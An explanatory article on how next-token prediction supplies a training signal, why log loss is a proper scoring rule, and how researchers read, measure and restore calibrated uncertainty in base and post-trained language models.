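# Next-token prediction as a source of training signal, and how to teach language models to express uncertainty or abstain

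## How next-token prediction makes its own training signal

Developers train large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, on next-token prediction. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training uses an enormous quantity of ordinary writing and adjusts the model little by little so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens people actually wrote. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is the token that comes next in it. Researchers call this kind of training self-supervised learning.

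At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training favours probabilities that match how often each token actually comes next. So besides fluency, the model gains usable information about its own uncertainty. An assistant built on the model may not report that information, and assistants often state wrong answers as smoothly as right ones. Getting them to say how sure they are, or to abstain (decline to answer because they do not know), takes further training, and what that training can achieve depends on what the model learned from next-token prediction.

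### One sentence, five labels

If each word is one token, the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" yields five training examples, each pairing a prefix with the token that follows it.

| Text so far | Next token (the label) | Model's probability for it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | is | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Paris is | the | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| Paris is the | capital | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Paris is the capital | of | 0.80 | 0.22 |
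| Paris is the capital of | France | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The probabilities are made up, but training software does get its labels this way. It takes a run of tokens as the input and the same run, shifted by one place, as the targets. A text of a thousand tokens therefore supplies 999 labels, and texts are plentiful. In *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 500 billion tokens to pretrain a set of fairly small experimental models.

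The five predictions also combine into one number for the whole sentence. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a sequence equals the product of the probabilities of its parts, each taken given everything before it:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Given that the text opens with "Paris", the model in the table gives the rest of the sentence a probability of 0.20 × 0.15 × 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.60, or about 0.0043. Splitting the text into single predictions loses nothing, because the chain rule holds for any distribution over sequences. A good enough next-token predictor could therefore in principle reproduce any such distribution, including those over worked solutions and plans. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) regard this as arguably the most tempting defence of the method, but argue against it.

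Multiplying thousands of small probabilities is awkward, so training uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With "France" at 0.6, the loss is 0.51. At 0.05 it would have been 3.00, and at 1 it would have been 0. Averaging over all the tokens gives the cross-entropy loss, which is 1.09 for the table. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, works through the same calculation for the sentence "I really like chocolate" and notes that the result is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity itself is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, here about 3, which is the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely options.

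### What one label does to every other token

The program that adjusts the model needs to know which way to push. Inside the model every token in the vocabulary has a raw score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Write z for the scores and y for the token that really came next. The loss is then −z(y) + ln Σ exp z(k), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Its derivative with respect to the score of a token j works out to

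p(j) − 1 if j is the token that came next, and p(j) if it is not.

The gradient is the list of predicted probabilities minus the "one-hot" target, a list with a 1 at the token that occurred and a 0 everywhere else.

Suppose that after "Paris is the capital of" the model gives "France" a probability of 0.6, "the" 0.15 and "fashion" 0.05, and spreads the rest over other tokens. If the actual next token is "France", the gradient is −0.4 for "France", +0.15 for "the" and +0.05 for "fashion". Training moves each score against its gradient, so this single label raises the score of "France" and lowers the score of every other token in the vocabulary in proportion to its probability. If "France" had started at 0.05, the upward push would have been 0.95 instead of 0.4.

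The correction doesn't depend on whether a continuation is true. The word "the" might have begun "the French Republic", which would be accurate, but training still pushes it down three times as hard as "fashion". Repetition corrects for this, because other texts do continue with "the", and there training pushes it up. If writers follow a given prefix with token j in a share q(j) of cases, the average gradient on j is p(j) − q(j), where p(j) is the model's probability for j. The average gradient is zero exactly when p(j) equals q(j), so training settles, if it gets that far, when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows the prefix.

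### Why log loss favours true probabilities

Statisticians call losses like this proper scoring rules. A scoring rule grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, write the condition for a proper rule as S(p, q) ≤ S(q, q), meaning that when outcomes follow the distribution q, no forecast p has a better expected score than q itself.

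Suppose a text continues with A 70% of the time and with B 30% of the time. A forecast of 0.7 for A gives an average log loss of 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204, or 0.611. A forecast of 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303, or 0.765, because the loss is slightly lower when A occurs but much higher when B does. No other forecast beats 0.7, since the expected loss −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), where q is the true probability of A and p is the forecast, has zero slope only where p = q. Gibbs' inequality extends this result to any number of outcomes, and *TokenPB* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, gives the short proof.

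Some plausible-looking losses would reward overconfidence. One example is 1 minus the probability given to the actual outcome. If A happens seven times in ten and B happens the other three, forecasting A at 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.42, forecasting 0.9 gives 0.34, and forecasting 1 gives 0.30. A model trained on this loss would drift towards certainty about A, and its forecasts would not reflect how often B happens.

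Even a perfect forecaster has a loss of 0.611, because the text itself is unpredictable at that point. Any model's loss is this minimum plus an excess for forecasting badly, which is 0.154 for the 0.9 forecast.

The Brier score is another strictly proper rule, and it will matter later for grading the confidence that a model puts into words. It is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 or 0, and lower is better. In the A-and-B example, stating 0.7 gives an average score of 0.21 and stating 0.9 gives 0.25, so 0.7 is better, as it is under log loss. The penalties differ at the extremes. If a model puts 0.999 on A and B occurs, the log loss is 6.9, while the Brier score can never exceed 1.

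Shao and colleagues give a practical reason for using the logarithm in pretraining. Log loss is the only strictly proper rule that is also local, meaning that it needs only the probability of the text that occurred. A Brier score for a whole text would need the probability of every possible text, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. They get around this by applying the Brier score to one token at a time, where the only alternatives are the other tokens in the vocabulary. They fine-tuned two open models, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, with such losses and reported better translations and summaries, so the logarithm is convenient but other losses can work too.

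A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A strictly proper loss pulls a model towards calibrated predictions, and researchers have found large pretrained models fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. But the mathematics only shows which predictions minimize the loss, and a real model may not reach them. The proof in *TokenPB* assumes a model that can represent any function, while real models have limited size and data.

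A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still know little about individual questions. If A is the right answer 70% of the time, a forecaster who gives A a 70% probability on every question is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which questions are the exceptions. The Brier score reflects this difference, averaging 0.21 for this forecaster and 0 for one who knows every answer.

### From Shannon's guessing game to GPT

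Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published an experiment in 1951 in which people guessed a passage of English one letter at a time. From the number of guesses they needed, he estimated that printed English carries between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per letter, far less than random letters would carry. His 1948 theory had already linked prediction to compression. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for an event of probability p, so "France" takes 0.74 bits with a model that gave it a probability of 0.6 and 4.32 bits with one that gave it 0.05. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor.

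Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had trained a neural network to predict the next word by 2000, and Tomas Mikolov and colleagues used recurrent networks for the task in 2010. OpenAI's first GPT followed in 2018. In 2020, GPT-3 showed that a large model trained only to predict the next token could translate or answer questions when given a few examples in its prompt. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite a 2022 comparison in which Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that language models were better than humans at predicting the next token of web text.

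### What happens after pretraining

A model that has only learned to predict text is called a base model. When given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which is all the training that comes after the base model. One part of post-training is fine-tuning on examples. People or other models write questions with good answers, and the model learns to predict those answers. The loss is usually the same cross-entropy as in pretraining, applied to different texts. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

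The other part is reinforcement learning. The model writes its own complete answer, a grader scores it, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less probable. The grader may be a second model that imitates human preferences, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a calculation gives the right number. Developers call the rewards from such checks verifiable rewards.

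Pretraining provides a much denser signal than reinforcement learning. A thousand-token passage in pretraining has a label at almost every position, whereas a thousand-token answer in reinforcement learning may receive only one number, which doesn't show which token made the answer worse. But a reward can depend on whether this particular model got this particular question right, which no text in the corpus contains.

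Wu and colleagues make the comparison exact by treating the choice of each token as a complete episode of reinforcement learning and deriving the reward that would produce the cross-entropy gradient. The reward is 1/p for the correct token, where p is the probability the model currently gives it, and 0 for every other token. If "France" has a probability of 0.6, the reward is 1.67, and at 0.05 it is 20. At 0.05, a model that had to find "France" by sampling would do so once in twenty tries on average, and the reward of 20 exactly offsets that rarity. Cross-entropy gives the same average gradient without sampling, since the text supplies the correct token every time. Wrong tokens receive no penalty, but their total probability falls as that of "France" rises, because softmax makes all the probabilities sum to 1.

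A developer can change the reward for predicting the true token. Wu and colleagues amplified it, which makes the model's predictions more peaked. They found that models pretrained this way reached about the same perplexity as models with flatter predictions and then did better in reinforcement learning on mathematics. However, Shao and colleagues cite a uniqueness result showing that a loss that depends only on the true token's probability cannot be proper unless it is logarithmic. The amplified version therefore lacks a guarantee that matters for calibration, namely that the true frequencies are the best forecast.

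### Next-token loss in 2026

In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's internal figures for pretraining loss and proposed perplexity as a yardstick for shared safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. At those losses, the typical (geometric-mean) probability of the true token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Small changes in loss evidently go with large changes in what a model can do.

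The measurements cover 13 models and use a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the measurements. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts this ratio at roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

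People disagree about what caused the bend. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied its accumulated research all at once. The data fit this explanation reasonably well, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference on the chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. Mowshowitz also relays a concern about the metric. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and changing the tokens changes the loss per token.

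The models' abilities improved rapidly during those flat years, so much of that progress doesn't show up in the loss. According to Techkoll, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, says large-scale reinforcement learning made his company's models much more capable but barely changed their loss. Ivanov measures this effect for models with downloadable weights in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among reasoning models whose base models have equal perplexity, scores on a broad capability index still rise about half as fast as they do at the open-weight frontier. If post-training can change that much while the loss barely changes, the loss won't show whether an assistant admits ignorance either. A falling loss does show that base models' probabilities are getting closer to the truth, at least about OpenAI's code.

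### True text in training, its own text in use

One limit of the method is that the model always trains on prefixes written by people. Even if it predicts the fifth token badly, the prefix for the sixth contains the correct fifth token, an arrangement known as teacher forcing. In use, the model appends each token it picks and continues from there, including any mistakes.

The usual criticism of next-token prediction is that errors accumulate as the model generates text. Bachmann and Nagarajan calculate that if a model errs on each token with probability 0.01, the chance of at least one error exceeds 0.86 by the 200th token. They consider the criticism fair but shallow, because those who make it accept that the model predicts each next token well. If it does, a program that checked the steps and backtracked after an error might still recover the right answer.

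Their own argument is that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to predict well at all. They demonstrate this with a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point. The model receives a shuffled list of all the links and must write out the path to a named end point. During training it sees the true path so far, so from the second step onwards it can look up the next link in the list and never has to plan. Only the first step requires working out which path leads to the end point, and once the model has learned to look up the rest, that single token provides too little signal to learn from.

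Bachmann and Nagarajan's models fitted as many as 200,000 examples perfectly, but on new puzzles of the same shape they did no better than picking a path at random. Even models trained from scratch learned the task when they had to write the path backwards, from goal to start. The puzzle is artificial, and the researchers only conjecture that the result extends to tasks like story-writing. Still, it shows that a model can learn less from a label at every token than the number of labels suggests, because it can predict some of those tokens without learning the task.

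The label is a problem for teaching uncertainty because it is simply what the author wrote next. Whoever wrote "Paris is the capital of France" knew the fact, and training pushes the model towards "France" whether or not the model has any grounds for it. If an obscure fact, such as a minor official's birthday, appears only once in the corpus, the label is the date and never "I don't know", even though "I don't know" would be the accurate reply from a model that hasn't seen the date before. When "I don't know" does appear in a text, it reflects the writer's ignorance.

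The probabilities alone do not fix this. In the Paris example, the model assigned 0.6 to "France", and half of the remaining 0.4 went to "the" and "fashion", which reflects uncertainty about wording, not geography. The labels in the corpus also do not depend on whether the model knows the answer.

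## Reading uncertainty from a pretrained model's probabilities

As the Paris example showed, a base model's probabilities reflect uncertainty about both facts and phrasing. Before training a model to express uncertainty, it makes sense to find out how much of it one can already read from the model. Researchers have several methods for this, ranging from one that needs no computation beyond generating the answer to one that can require sampling fifty answers to every question.

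### Multiple choice, where one token is the whole answer

The simplest remedy is to give the model lettered options, so that it has no choice of phrasing, and read off the probability of each letter. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) did this with Anthropic's base models. The largest, with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), was well calibrated across the multiple-choice tasks of BIG Bench, a large public test collection, and even on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that language models of the time often got wrong. Calibration generally improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt.

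Calibration depended a good deal on the question format. It got worse when the model had to write out its chosen option in full instead of giving a letter, and when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", which the model picked too rarely. Comparing concrete options is evidently easier than judging that all of them are wrong.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the subject widely known with two calibration plots. On an exam-style multiple-choice test, GPT-4's probabilities for the options tracked its accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterward. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that on medical exam questions, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability were right 55% of the time.

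### Readouts for answers in free text

Most questions don't come with answer options, and the model can phrase its answer in many ways. For these questions, the readout that takes the least extra compute is the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens, because the model already computes each token's probability as it writes. This mean is the negative of the cross-entropy loss on those tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their logarithms average −0.34, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.71 per token.

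Kadavath and colleagues averaged the loss over tokens because a sum would make every long answer look doubtful, and they found that right answers to trivia questions tended to have a lower loss. But the average still includes uncertainty about phrasing. Averaging is also something of a rule of thumb. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) reports that it made a large difference on the question set CoQA, where answers vary in length, and none on TriviaQA, where nearly all answers are very short.

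Another approach is to ask the model whether a proposed answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues showed the model a question and an answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and read the probability of "(A)", which they called P(True). This requires one more short run of the model, but because the verdict is a single token, its probability isn't split among different phrasings.

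Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to stay near 50% and was poorly calibrated, although it did separate right answers from wrong ones. With twenty examples, it was reasonably calibrated. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped further on short questions, but less on long outputs such as computer programs. The models also had more trouble judging their own answers than those of smaller models. One possible reason is that a model's own answer is, almost by definition, one that it rates as plausible.

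The most expensive approach is to sample many answers and see whether they agree. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each, with these invented results:

| Capital of Australia? | Times | Capital of France? | Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | Paris | 3 |
| It's Canberra | 2 | It's Paris | 2 |
| Sydney | 2 | The capital is Paris | 2 |
| Canberra is the capital | 1 | Paris is the capital | 1 |
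| It's Sydney | 1 | Paris, France | 1 |
| Melbourne | 1 | France's capital is Paris | 1 |

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It equals −Σ p ln p over the possible outcomes and is zero when one outcome is certain. If every distinct string counts as an outcome, both columns have shares of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their entropy is therefore 1.70, and by this measure the model is as unsure about France as about Australia.

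Grouping the answers by meaning separates the two cases. The Australian answers fall into groups of six (Canberra), three (Sydney) and one (Melbourne). Their semantic entropy, the entropy over groups, is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.90. The French answers form one group, so their semantic entropy is 0. A simpler measure is semantic confidence, the share of answers in the largest group, which is 0.6 for Australia and 1 for France. Semantic confidence is a probability, so one can compare it directly with accuracy, whereas semantic entropy only ranks questions by uncertainty.

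Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. They used a small language model trained to recognise implication to judge this. Checked against 300 answers that the researchers labelled by hand, it was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. They then added up the probabilities that the main model gave to the strings in each group. Counting the answers in each group, as in the example above, also works. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used counting for GPT-4, whose probabilities OpenAI did not then expose. On other models, they found that counting performed about as well as adding up probabilities.

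Grouping answers can also introduce errors. One model, asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, sometimes gave the year and sometimes the exact date. The software treated these as different answers, so it reported uncertainty where there was none.

Nearly all of the compute goes into generating the answers rather than comparing them. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than twenty answers are often enough. The number matters more for semantic confidence, because the largest group's share of the answers is only an estimate of its true share. If the true share is 0.6, the standard error is about 0.15 with ten samples and about 0.07 with fifty. Ten samples are therefore enough to flag a doubtful question but not to distinguish 60% confidence from 70%.

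### Calibration and telling right answers from wrong ones

A reliability diagram shows whether a model's probabilities are calibrated. It groups answers into bins by confidence, often ten, and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and overconfidence puts points below it. The expected calibration error summarizes the diagram as the average absolute difference between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

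AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Assigning confidences at random gives 0.5 on average, and ranking every right answer above every wrong one gives 1. Only the order of the answers by confidence matters, so halving every confidence would leave the AUROC unchanged.

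The risk-coverage curve is the most direct way to evaluate a system that may abstain. It plots the error rate among answered questions as coverage grows from the few questions the system is most confident about to all of them. Farquhar and colleagues plot the same relationship as accuracy on the questions that remain after the system rejects those it is least confident about.

Three made-up models show how far these measures can diverge. Each answers 100 questions and gets 60 right.

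| Model's confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Error rate among answers at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every question | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 40% |
| 0.99 on the 60 right answers, 0.90 on the 40 wrong ones | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0% |
| 0.9 on 50 questions (45 right), 0.3 on the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 10% |

The model that reports 0.6 for every answer is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to abstain. The model that reports 0.99 and 0.90 is badly overconfident, but abstaining whenever it reports less than 0.95 would remove every wrong answer. It has the worst Brier score of the three because the Brier score penalizes overconfidence as well as poor separation.

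This divergence appears in another readout from Kadavath and colleagues' paper, P(IK), the probability that "I know". They gave the model an extra output and trained it to predict how often the model would answer a trivia question correctly, using 30 sampled answers per question. On arithmetic, the trivia-trained readout separated the questions very well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but had a Brier score of 0.194. On writing Python functions, the AUROC was only 0.687, yet the Brier score was better, at 0.164. When they added arithmetic and other tasks to the training, the AUROC for arithmetic rose modestly to 0.987, while the Brier score fell to 0.042. This suggests that most of the original error on arithmetic was in the scale of the probabilities rather than the ranking of the questions.

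A readout like this reflects, to a small extent, what a particular model knows and not just how hard a question is in general. Kadavath and colleagues took two models with different pretraining data and looked at trivia questions that only one of them got right. One model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only it could answer and 0.408 on those that only the other could.

Correcting the scale of a model's confidence scores is much easier than making them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A few hundred graded answers are enough to fit a curve that maps reported confidence to observed accuracy. Such a curve would completely fix the overconfident model in the table, but it can't help the model that always reports 0.6, because every answer would still get the same confidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) fits such curves to three signals: the confidence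 that an answer's wording conveys, token probability, and semantic uncertainty from 20 sampled answers. Semantic uncertainty gave the largest improvement in calibration on all three benchmarks.

Semantic entropy also does well at ranking. Farquhar and colleagues compared uncertainty measures over 30 combinations of tasks and models, with ten sampled answers per question. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, against 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy over strings. They tested 2023 chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and P(True) seemed to improve with size, so the gap may be smaller today.

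The method works because many errors are arbitrary and vary between samples. In Kuhn and colleagues' experiments on TriviaQA, ten samples contained 1.9 different meanings on average when the model got the question right and 3.9 when it got it wrong. The method can't catch an error that the model makes consistently. If a misconception is common in the training text, all ten samples may repeat it, giving a semantic entropy of zero and a semantic confidence of 100%. For programs, entropy over strings can be high even when the model is right, since Kadavath and colleagues found that their larger models often wrote many different correct programs for the same task.

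### Why next-token training might calibrate whole answers

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that semantic confidence is usually calibrated in base models, and proposed an explanation. There was no obvious reason to expect this, because next-token training never scores a group of answers.

The argument starts from a slightly overconfident model. When its largest group of answers has a 70% share, that group is right only 60% of the time. An easy fix is to multiply the probability of every string in that group by 0.64 whenever the model's semantic confidence is 70%, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. This lowers the group's share to 60%. The relative probabilities of "Paris" and "It's Paris" stay the same, so the loss from phrasing does not rise. The average loss for choosing between the largest group and everything else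 falls from 0.696 to 0.673. Pretraining accumulates many small improvements like this, so a well-trained base model should already have learned this one.

Nakkiran and colleagues turn this into a theorem that holds for any rule for grouping answers and any distribution of questions with reference answers. The model's confidence in its largest group is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of the kind just described lowers the model's expected loss. These adjustments raise or lower the probability of the largest group by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence in it.

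The proof applies the gradient from the previous section, predicted probability minus outcome, to whole answers instead of tokens. Suppose an adjustment adds an amount τ(c) to the log-probability of every string in the largest group when the model's confidence is c. The expected loss initially changes at a rate equal to the average of τ(c) × (c − r), where r is 1 if the group is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a calibrated model, c − r averages zero at every level of confidence, so the rate is zero whatever τ is. Because the loss is also convex (bowl-shaped) in these scores, a larger adjustment can't lower it either. In a miscalibrated model, c − r has a nonzero average at some level of confidence, so an adjustment that acts only at that level can lower the loss.

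The theorem holds for every model, good or bad, so it doesn't show that real models are calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues need two further steps to show that, and neither has a full proof.

One assumption is that, after pretraining, no adjustment a base model could easily learn would lower its loss further. Jarosław Błasiok and colleagues proposed this in 2023 and later proved a related but weaker result. The assumption is fairly modest, since it doesn't require the model to be the best possible predictor. But it also has to hold separately for each kind of question, because a model could have an excellent average loss over the whole web and still be miscalibrated on trivia.

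The other step concerns which adjustments are easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make answers that name Paris less likely, it has to start with the first token. Lowering the probability of "Paris" is straightforward. Whether to lower the probability of "It's" depends on how often answers that begin with "It's" go on to name Paris, so the model has to estimate which answer it is likely to give. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the model has such estimates at every point in the answer, a small extra circuit can make the adjustment. The adjustment is therefore easy to represent, and they conjecture that it is then also easy to learn.

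Together, the steps imply that a calibrated model must be able to predict, from the question alone, how often it will give each answer, counting answers with the same meaning as one. A model that would say Canberra six times in ten and Sydney three times meets this condition if it can predict those shares before writing its first token. Researchers can check this without an answer key, because the model only has to predict its own answers and doesn't need to know which one is right.

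### The test on base and post-trained models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA, and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and OpenMathInstruct (mostly competition problems). They took up to 10,000 questions from each dataset and sampled 50 answers per question.

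Each prompt contained five solved examples and asked for one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. Chain-of-thought was used only on the mathematics sets. Simple software extracted and compared the final answers to the mathematics questions. For the other questions, another language model reduced each response to a short answer and grouped the answers that agreed.

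Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly every case. Answering in a sentence rather than a word made little difference, although sentences allow far more variation in phrasing. Model size also made little difference, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improves with size, but they measured the probabilities of lettered options, so the two results don't conflict.

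A small calibrated model may be of little use. If it is right on 10% of hard questions and has about 10% confidence in each answer, it is calibrated in the same way as the model that always reported 0.6. Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration but not separation, so their results show that base models' confidence matches how often they are right, but not that it distinguishes correct answers from errors.

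Their theory also allows for some miscalibrated base models, because it covers only questions that resemble the training text. They would not be surprised by miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues did find good calibration on TruthfulQA, but their prompts included the answer options.

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, mostly through overconfidence. The theory predicts calibration only for models trained with cross-entropy or another proper loss, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a model for producing good answers, not for giving each answer its true probability. If "Canberra" is rewarded more often than "Sydney", the model gets the most reward by always answering "Canberra", even if its evidence supports only 60% confidence in that answer.

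The broad comparison mixes many kinds of post-training, so Nakkiran and colleagues also followed one model, Mistral-7B, through two stages of it. They measured the base model, a version fine-tuned on example conversations, and that version after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. The first two, both trained with cross-entropy, were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. This is the most informative comparison in the paper because the three models share a pretraining run and calibration worsened when the type of loss changed, though it covers only one model family. DPO also had the worst calibration of the methods compared in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025).

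### Chain-of-thought

Chain-of-thought reasoning made even base models miscalibrated. When they reasoned before answering, they were unexpectedly underconfident on both mathematics sets. On school arithmetic, the most common of the fifty answers was almost always right, but it often had only a modest majority or less because many individual chains of reasoning went wrong. A model might therefore have 60% confidence in answers that are right nearly every time. The same base models were calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately, so the mathematics itself didn't cause the underconfidence. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on school arithmetic and overconfident on competition problems.

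The condition for calibration explains why reasoning would matter. A model that needs five steps of reasoning to reach its final answer can't predict that answer from the question alone.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this directly on Qwen base models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a small add-on to give, straight from the question, the final answers the model would have reached in each style. The add-on performed worst for chain-of-thought and for the smallest model answering in sentences, and those cases also had the worst calibration. The evidence is only suggestive because it consists of 15 data points from one dataset, but the experiment tests the proposed cause as well as its effect.

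For models that reason, it also matters when confidence is measured. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before the reasoning, which concerns whether the model can solve the question, from confidence after it, which concerns whether this particular answer is right. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, its confidence should be 60% before it starts, but the right figure may be 95% or 5% once it has finished and checked its work. A share of fifty samples estimates only the confidence before reasoning.

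### How much survives post-training

Post-training seems to distort a model's uncertainty more than it destroys it. Kadavath and colleagues studied models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which looked very badly calibrated. They raised the temperature to 2.5, which means dividing the model's raw scores by 2.5 before the softmax. This flattens the probabilities, so with two options, a 95% probability becomes 76%. The same temperature largely repaired calibration on three tests. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature could undo, and developers have since made that kind of training far more intensive.

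A base model can also help to correct the confidence of a post-trained one. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) does this without graded answers. On medical multiple-choice questions, its method cut the calibration error of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, post-trained by fine-tuning and DPO, from 25.2% to 5.4%. The two models can come from different families. Using Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, the method cut the calibration error of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 21.2% to 7.0%. Better-calibrated base models gave better corrections.

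Post-trained models' probabilities appear to be more reliable for ranking answers than for estimating how likely each one is to be right. Nakkiran and colleagues cite work by Benjamin Plaut and colleagues, who found that chat models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions are miscalibrated but still predict which answers are right. Farquhar and colleagues' AUROC of 0.79 also came from post-trained models. A developer who wants a chat model to abstain on its most doubtful questions can therefore still use these readouts, but has to set the cut-off by testing on graded questions, because answers with a reading of 90% may not be right 90% of the time.

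### Long outputs

These results all concern single answers, usually short ones. Over hundreds of tokens, even a base model's uncertainty becomes less well calibrated. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studies this using entropy calibration, a form of calibration suited to long text. A model is entropy calibrated when its average loss on text it generates (its entropy) equals its average loss on text people wrote (its log loss). The two would be equal if the model's probabilities were exactly right.

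They measured base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, short stories and programming solutions of up to 1,024 tokens. On human text, the loss per token stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on. On the models' own text, the entropy per token kept rising, meaning that the models grew less certain as they wrote. Earlier work had found that text quality declines as this happens.

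The cause is teacher forcing, which never exposes a model to its own mistakes. Cao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simplified model that goes off course whenever it produces a token it saw only once in training. Such tokens make up a smaller share of larger training sets, but how quickly that share falls depends on how common rare words are. If the frequency of the word at rank i is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing a once-seen token scales as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training tokens. For code, α is about 1.5, so the exponent is about −1/3. For ordinary prose, α is close to 1 and the exponent is close to 0, so more data hardly helps.

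The measurements were close to this. As models grew, the gap between entropy and loss shrank with an exponent of about −0.3 on code and −0.05 on prose. Even at −0.10, cutting the gap to a tenth of its size would take ten billion times as much data. Three datasets are too few to confirm the explanation, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, but the lack of progress on prose is clear in all four model families.

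Developers still get coherent long texts by lowering the temperature or using post-trained models. Both methods reduce entropy, but they do so by giving too little probability to things that people write, which raises the loss on human text. The largest post-trained models ended up with too little entropy. Cao and colleagues prove that a model could in principle be corrected without raising this loss, by adjusting the probability of each candidate token according to how uncertain the text after it would be. Their procedure is impractical because it requires a separate predictor for every position and every token in the vocabulary.

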